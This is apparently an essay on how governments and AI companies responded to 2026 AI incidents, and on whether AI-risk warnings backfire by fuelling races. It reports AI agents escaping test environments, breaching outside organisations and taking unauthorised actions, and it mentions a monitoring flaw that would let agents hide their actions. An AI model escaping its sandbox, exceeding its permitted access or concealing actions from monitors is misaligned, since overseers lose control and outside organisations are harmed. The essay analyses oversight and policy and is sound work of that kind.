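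| OpenAI pauses training again after another escape | 69 | No | Over |
| Trump and six companies sign an accord | 78 | No | Stands |
| Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | 83 | No | Report due in February 2027 |
| Anthropic gives METR staff access to its systems | 94 | No | Stands |
| OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | 126 | No | First phase |
| Federal law on AI safety | None after 141 | | Several bills pending |

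On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This is better evidence about misbehaving systems than anything available in 2023, and the public has it because companies chose to investigate and publish what they found.

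### Pauses that lasted days

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's slowdown in August to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and lasted two weeks, and the company started its largest planned run on 28 August.

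On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

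The eleven-day pause was short, but it probably did more for safety than many longer deliberations, because it exposed real flaws and OpenAI fixed them. Outsiders can confirm only some of this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

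OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits users set or at telling them what it had done. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at half the price of the previous Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's rules call for halting development at this level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that the protections it had built for Astra were enough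 for Terra. That may be consistent with its rules, since it also reports that Terra is better than its predecessor at staying within scope, but OpenAI itself wrote the rules, ran the tests and decided that Terra had passed.

Anthropic's pledge shows how easily a company can change such rules. From 2023 it had promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). OpenAI paused twice within the next eight months, so the newsletter Transformer was premature in calling the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Still, a company that expects its rivals to keep going will find it much harder to pause for months than for days.

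### Letting outsiders in

Amodei proposed a way around that problem in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. AI company employees made a similar appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

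Apollo Research explains why evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the July attack, which came from a model still in development. The danger also depends on things a model test doesn't cover, such as whether a company monitors all the agents it runs.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR now had access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object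 to them. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic seems to have compromised, though the companies still choose who evaluates them.

A month later, OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a widely read commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the agreements. But he concluded that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

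In October OpenAI had also fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Whichever account is correct, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

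Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. The companies promise internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Crowell & Moring compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden got from similar companies in 2023. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is legally risky because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

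Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised never to "stifle" AI. A few days before the signing, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could help the two governments contain an incident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

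On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). It must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. At its first meeting it set out how to ensure the companies carry out the accord, Clayton told CNBC, quoted in RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its charter reportedly also proposes considering a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That would be a change, because the public learned of the July attack from the companies themselves.

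### Bills without a law

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began during a test with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it.

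Other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model, and on what grounds:

- The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA review powerful models before release for help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.
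- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.
- Anthropic's own draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model, but only if there is a foreseeable danger that it will soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has done harm on that scale.

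Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that senators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The next day, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described a Republican and a Democratic senator pressing their leaders for a vote on another AI bill.

Much of the disagreement is about whether federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues that a weak federal law with such a bar would put the country on a path to inaction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that an earlier federal draft relied on tests and certified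 assessors that didn't exist yet, so cancelling state laws first could leave nothing in force. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, has since proposed that federal rules replace only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed.

The elections of November 2026 made a federal AI law more likely. Democrats won both houses, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while Republicans hold the White House. Overriding a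 veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January is a limit on selling advanced chips to China, which isn't a response to the danger of misaligned AI.

### Barnett's forecast after three years

In November 2023 Barnett estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. As of December 2026 no federal law has such requirements. The pending American AI Security Act focuses on dangerous abilities, which a model can have without deceiving anyone. The audits in the FRONTIER Act, also pending, could include tests for deception if auditors knew how to run them.

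California has come closest with SB 53, which requires companies to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A state law might count under Barnett's wording, "in the United States", but this provision requires companies only to report deception, not to look for it.

Three years without such a law should lower the forecast a little. If the law had been equally likely to arrive in any year, a 60% chance at the start would now be 49%, and a 90% chance would be 81%. Barnett could fairly answer that he expected rules to follow as AI became more powerful, so most of the probability belonged in the later years. His forecast also has eight years left, with presidential elections in 2028 and 2032.

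Other forecasters disagree widely. In February 2026, bettors on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave an 82% chance to rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035. That figure was shown beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which resolved to no. In June, forecasters gave 45% to Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, also before 2035. The Metaculus question requires accredited evaluators, which explains some of the gap. Both figures date from before the July attack.

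Oliver Habryka doubted that governments would require any test that a deceptive AI couldn't pass, and so far he has been right. Six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's systems, but no law required this, so neither man's forecast covered it.

### Whether it is enough

The administration and the companies present voluntary oversight as a way to make AI safe without slowing it down. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, as he says risk management did at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. A better argument for this approach than trust in the companies is that evaluators are still working out what access they need and how to test. If a law had passed in August, it would have locked in the wrong methods. The AI Kill Switch Act, written within days, did not cover the incident that prompted it.

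Critics quoted by Formosa Deportiva compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect people from a financial crisis. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, thinks outside evaluators can't replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Krueger believes human extinction is more likely than not on the present course and would go much further, with enforceable international limits, perhaps by ending production of advanced AI chips. Because he considers today's tests immature, making them compulsory probably wouldn't satisfy him.

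The two tables support the critics on one point. Apart from bills that haven't passed, every response that came within weeks was voluntary, and most of the binding rules took more than a year. The 2023 executive order was binding and fairly quick, but it lasted only 15 months because a new president could revoke it. The laws in Europe and California have lasted better. A forecast in 2022 that people would ignore AI incidents would have been wrong, and so would a forecast that the United States would have binding federal rules by now.

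It's too early to say that Congress has failed to respond to the July attack. Governments took 28 months to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol, and few people call that sleepwalking. But CFCs did not become more dangerous from month to month, whereas in the 141 days after the attack OpenAI released at least three models that it rates as Critical for cybersecurity.

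## Responses to warnings that increased the risk

OpenAI began as a response to a warning. Its founders feared in 2015 that Google would develop dangerous AI first, so they set up a rival laboratory. Eleven years later, that laboratory's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sleepwalk bias concerns whether people act, and a forecaster who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about whether their action lowers the risk.

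A backfire is a response to a warning that raises the risk. In the dam example, a higher forecast always made the dam safer. But suppose a danger has a 30% chance of happening if nobody hears about it, and fear makes people act in ways that make it more likely. If a forecast of certain disaster would raise the risk by half, to 45%, and lower forecasts have proportionally smaller effects, the response function is *p* = 0.3(1 + 0.5*f*).

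If a forecaster publishes 30%, the risk rises to 34.5%. The self-consistent forecast is about 35%, which is higher than the risk would be if people didn't respond. If a campaigner exaggerates and publishes 90%, the risk rises to 43.5%. In this example, a forecaster who ignored people's response would be too optimistic, and a critic who suspected sleepwalk bias and told the forecaster to lower the forecast would make it less accurate.

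### The letter to Roosevelt

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, feared that German scientists would use the discovery to build a bomb. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. They wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled.

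Roosevelt first responded by appointing a committee, which provided only $6,000 for experiments. He did not approve a full-scale effort until October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. In 1942 the US Army took over the effort, which became the Manhattan Project. That year the German army decided that a bomb would take too long and largely gave up on it.

In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project that winter because the reason for it had gone, but hardly anyone else left. The Americans tested their first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered and then used two on Japan. Einstein said in 1947 that he wouldn't have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail.

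Without the letter, the bomb would probably have come at about the same time, since the British report did more to persuade Roosevelt. The fear of a German bomb, which scientists in both countries shared, mattered much more. It is hard to imagine a government at war spending about $2 billion on an untested weapon without that fear. Szilard's warning was reasonable given what he knew in 1939, but it was a mistake to carry on as before once the evidence had changed.

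Keeping the work secret also backfired. American and British physicists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission so that Germany couldn't use them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Soviet spies were already reporting on the British work, so Stalin would have learned of it anyway.

### Laboratories that grew out of fear

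The founders of OpenAI explained their reasons in emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world, and promised to support regulation.

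Altman predicted that society wouldn't prevent a dangerous technology, and he acted on the prediction by building it. Each new laboratory gives the others another reason to keep going, so acting on his forecast helped to make it come true. If sleepwalk bias made the forecast too gloomy, the bias also helped to increase the risk.

The emails also show that the competition began immediately. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or lose.

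It is disputed how far fear of AI motivated OpenAI's founders, though people can sincerely fear a technology and also want to control it. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes leaders who wanted to stop one company from monopolising AI and were soon fighting one another for power. By 2017 some of them feared that Musk "could become a dictator". The trial didn't settle the question, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

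Former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety repeated the pattern when they founded Anthropic in 2021. When Musk was planning another company in early 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz begged him on the blog thezvi not to do it, calling it the worst possible response to Musk's renewed fears about AI. Musk founded xAI that year. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong" (Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*).

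In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI (Smoking Robot (2023)). Other sources confirm the claim about DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, identifies the funder as Peter Thiel.

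But "more than anyone else" is hard to believe. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, since he was answering a critic who had been accusing companies like his of endangering everyone. Hagey also notes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so some of his influence came from that early enthusiasm, not from warnings that backfired.

Google would have worked on AI without OpenAI. It had bought DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers invented the neural network design behind ChatGPT in 2017. But it had kept its own chatbots from the public, and it released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI probably brought the public race forward by a year or more, though its effect on when AGI arrives is much less certain. ChatGPT also brought the public response forward, prompting much of the concern on which Barnett based his case against the assumption that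 humanity would be inattentive.

### Racing another country

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) describes the aim as developing AI that surpasses anything China has created. The original Manhattan Project was a race against Germany, which turned out not to have a serious bomb program.

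Critics saw little evidence in the report that China was racing towards AGI. They compared it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful, but by then the Americans were already building more of their own.

Warnings about AI contributed to this way of thinking, though probably not much. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone was working on controlling advanced AI. In June 2024 he argued in a widely read series of essays that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, partly so that it would have time to be careful. Some people working on AI safety blamed his essays for the commission's proposal. But governments compete over military technology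 without prompting from people who fear extinction, and the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022.

A national race can raise the risk in ways unrelated to speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate about the dangers. The race hasn't ruled out cooperation so far, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI.

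Supporters of a race can answer that if one country holds back alone, it may only give the lead to a less careful government. That argument is weaker if the other government would slow down too, but nobody can find that out without asking, and a country that has already decided its rival will never stop has little reason to ask.

### A model of the race

Some warnings can't backfire in this way. No company could protect people from the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer by making CFCs first. But a warning that AI will give its first owner enormous power does give people a reason to build it first, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the resulting race might go.

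In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

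If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team keeps complete safety.

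Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
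| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when enmity is lower and when *μ* is larger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team cuts corners on safety to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. Once teams know something, learning more can raise or lower the risk. In the third row, where enmity is moderate, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

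Every team in this model understands the danger perfectly. They race because each prefers a risky victory to a rival's success, so a forecaster could assume they are paying full attention and still expect a disaster. A warning about AI can also raise *e* if it persuades people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and everyone's capability known, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

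In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing, which gives some support to the claim that teams take more risks when they fall behind. They also considered whether their opponent had played safe before, which suggests that proof of a rival's caution can make people more careful. But a game among volunteers is only weak evidence about companies and governments.

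The claim that ignorance is safest is more doubtful. Ignorant teams in the model think that each team is equally likely to win, while the physicists who knew nothing of Germany's progress assumed the worst and worked faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. Evidence from the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let in could help companies slow down if it shows that a rival is being careful, but could speed them up if it shows that the rival is about to pull ahead.

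### Whether safety work can make a later failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a friend who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a death. They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk, and their argument has four premises:

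- A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting an event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Suppose a failure today would do one unit of damage, and that the damage grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of failure is 50% each year, the first failure comes in the second year on average, and its expected damage is 1.25 units. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance to 25% postpones the first failure to the fourth year on average, but doubles its expected damage to 2.5 units.

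The result depends mostly on the first premise, because whether the measure helps depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and whether it ends. If researchers learn to build safe systems after five years, the measure raises the chance of getting through without any failure from 3% to 24% and lowers the expected damage from 1.15 units to 1.02. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, the measure is harmful again, raising the expected damage from 1.24 to 1.63.

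Cappelen and colleagues consider this optimistic reply and reject it. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also gets harder to achieve with every step because it requires more and more precision, while causing damage requires none. If more powerful AI also helps with safety, safety might keep pace with danger on average, but a brief period in which danger got ahead would be enough for a failure. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI keeps growing more powerful without limit. But they don't make failure certain, since the world might halt development or find a reliable safety method, and the premise requires certainty.

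Another reply is that people can limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that people would have to build and run the net too, and that repairing harm is often harder than preventing it. But they concede that some measures both prevent harm and limit it. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Many precautions for AI look more like handles than like chalk, which only helps prevent a fall. A company that monitors its agents and can shut them down may prevent some failures and stop others early.

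A third reply is that we should look beyond the first failure, because people might learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That seems too quick, because an early failure is useful only if it changes what people do next. If they patch the fault and continue, the small disaster has happened and the large one can still follow.

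Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing small accidents may remove the warning shots that could win support for a ban on dangerous research. They think it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it is doubtful whether anyone may allow serious harm for a distant and uncertain benefit. Companies could also describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one might come too late to learn from.

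After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI repaired its safeguards and resumed training, which supports the objection about glitches. But one accident without any deaths is a weak test of the strategy.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead, and consider supporting faster automation for a while so that workers suffer enough to demand a ban. They acknowledge that this could also backfire, since mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power or give skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They add that campaigners would have little credibility if the public learned that the campaigners had wanted the harm.

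### Early alarms and violent reactions

After the extinction statement of 2023, some people who agreed with it worried that it had come too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would see benefits and some ordinary harms in the meantime. By 2028 the alarm might look as foolish as Ehrlich's predictions of famine, just as the real danger was approaching. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the alarm false. By late 2026 events had fit the second view better, because AI had become an election issue and companies were reporting attacks by their own systems. People could still lose interest if several quiet years followed.

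People can also respond to warnings with violence. On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to Transformer, he had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in a forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

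Transformer argues that warnings of catastrophe don't reliably turn people violent, since decades of climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives. It suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is reasonable, though climate campaigners seldom claim that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years. Someone who believes that about AI may find violence easier to justify, even if almost nobody acts on the belief. An attack could also weaken the peaceful response, because it gives opponents a reason to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fears.

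### A backfire claim that researchers tested

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* described such narratives as "fearmongering" and called for discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this position. If the critics are right, warnings about extinction make AI's existing harms worse.

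*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

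The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the first study, the headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms.

One estimate supports the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The combined evidence is against the distraction claim but doesn't rule out a small effect.

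Participants also read the headlines once and answered immediately. The critics also worry about how legislators spend their time and where research money goes, which a survey of the public can't measure. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks isn't "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

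### What the same responses achieved

The laboratories founded out of fear of AI have also done much of the research on making it safe. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Laboratories later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Sterri and Skjelbred note that it also made the systems useful enough to sell, which brought in more money for building stronger ones. This safety method therefore also helped speed up the race.

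Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which it later weakened, led to similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company whose founders had never worried about AI might not have made such a pledge, investigated its systems as openly or let outside evaluators in.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made the usual argument for careful AI laboratories, that if other groups will carry on whatever OpenAI does, at least one group near the front should care about alignment. This is a good argument if the others really would carry on at the same speed. It gets weaker with each new laboratory, because a second and a third add competitors without adding much care that the first didn't already provide. A careful laboratory also has to stay near the front to have any influence, and racing to stay there limits how careful it can be.

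The response function can include both effects. If racing adds 0.5*f* and protective work removes 0.8*f*, the risk becomes 0.3(1 − 0.3*f*), and the self-consistent forecast is about 28%, slightly below the 30% risk if nobody had heard the warning. If protective work removes only 0.3*f*, the forecast is about 32%. Nobody has measured either effect for AI. Most of the racing effect comes from people who respond by building the technology themselves, so a forecaster who expects a strong response to a warning also has to estimate how many people will do that.
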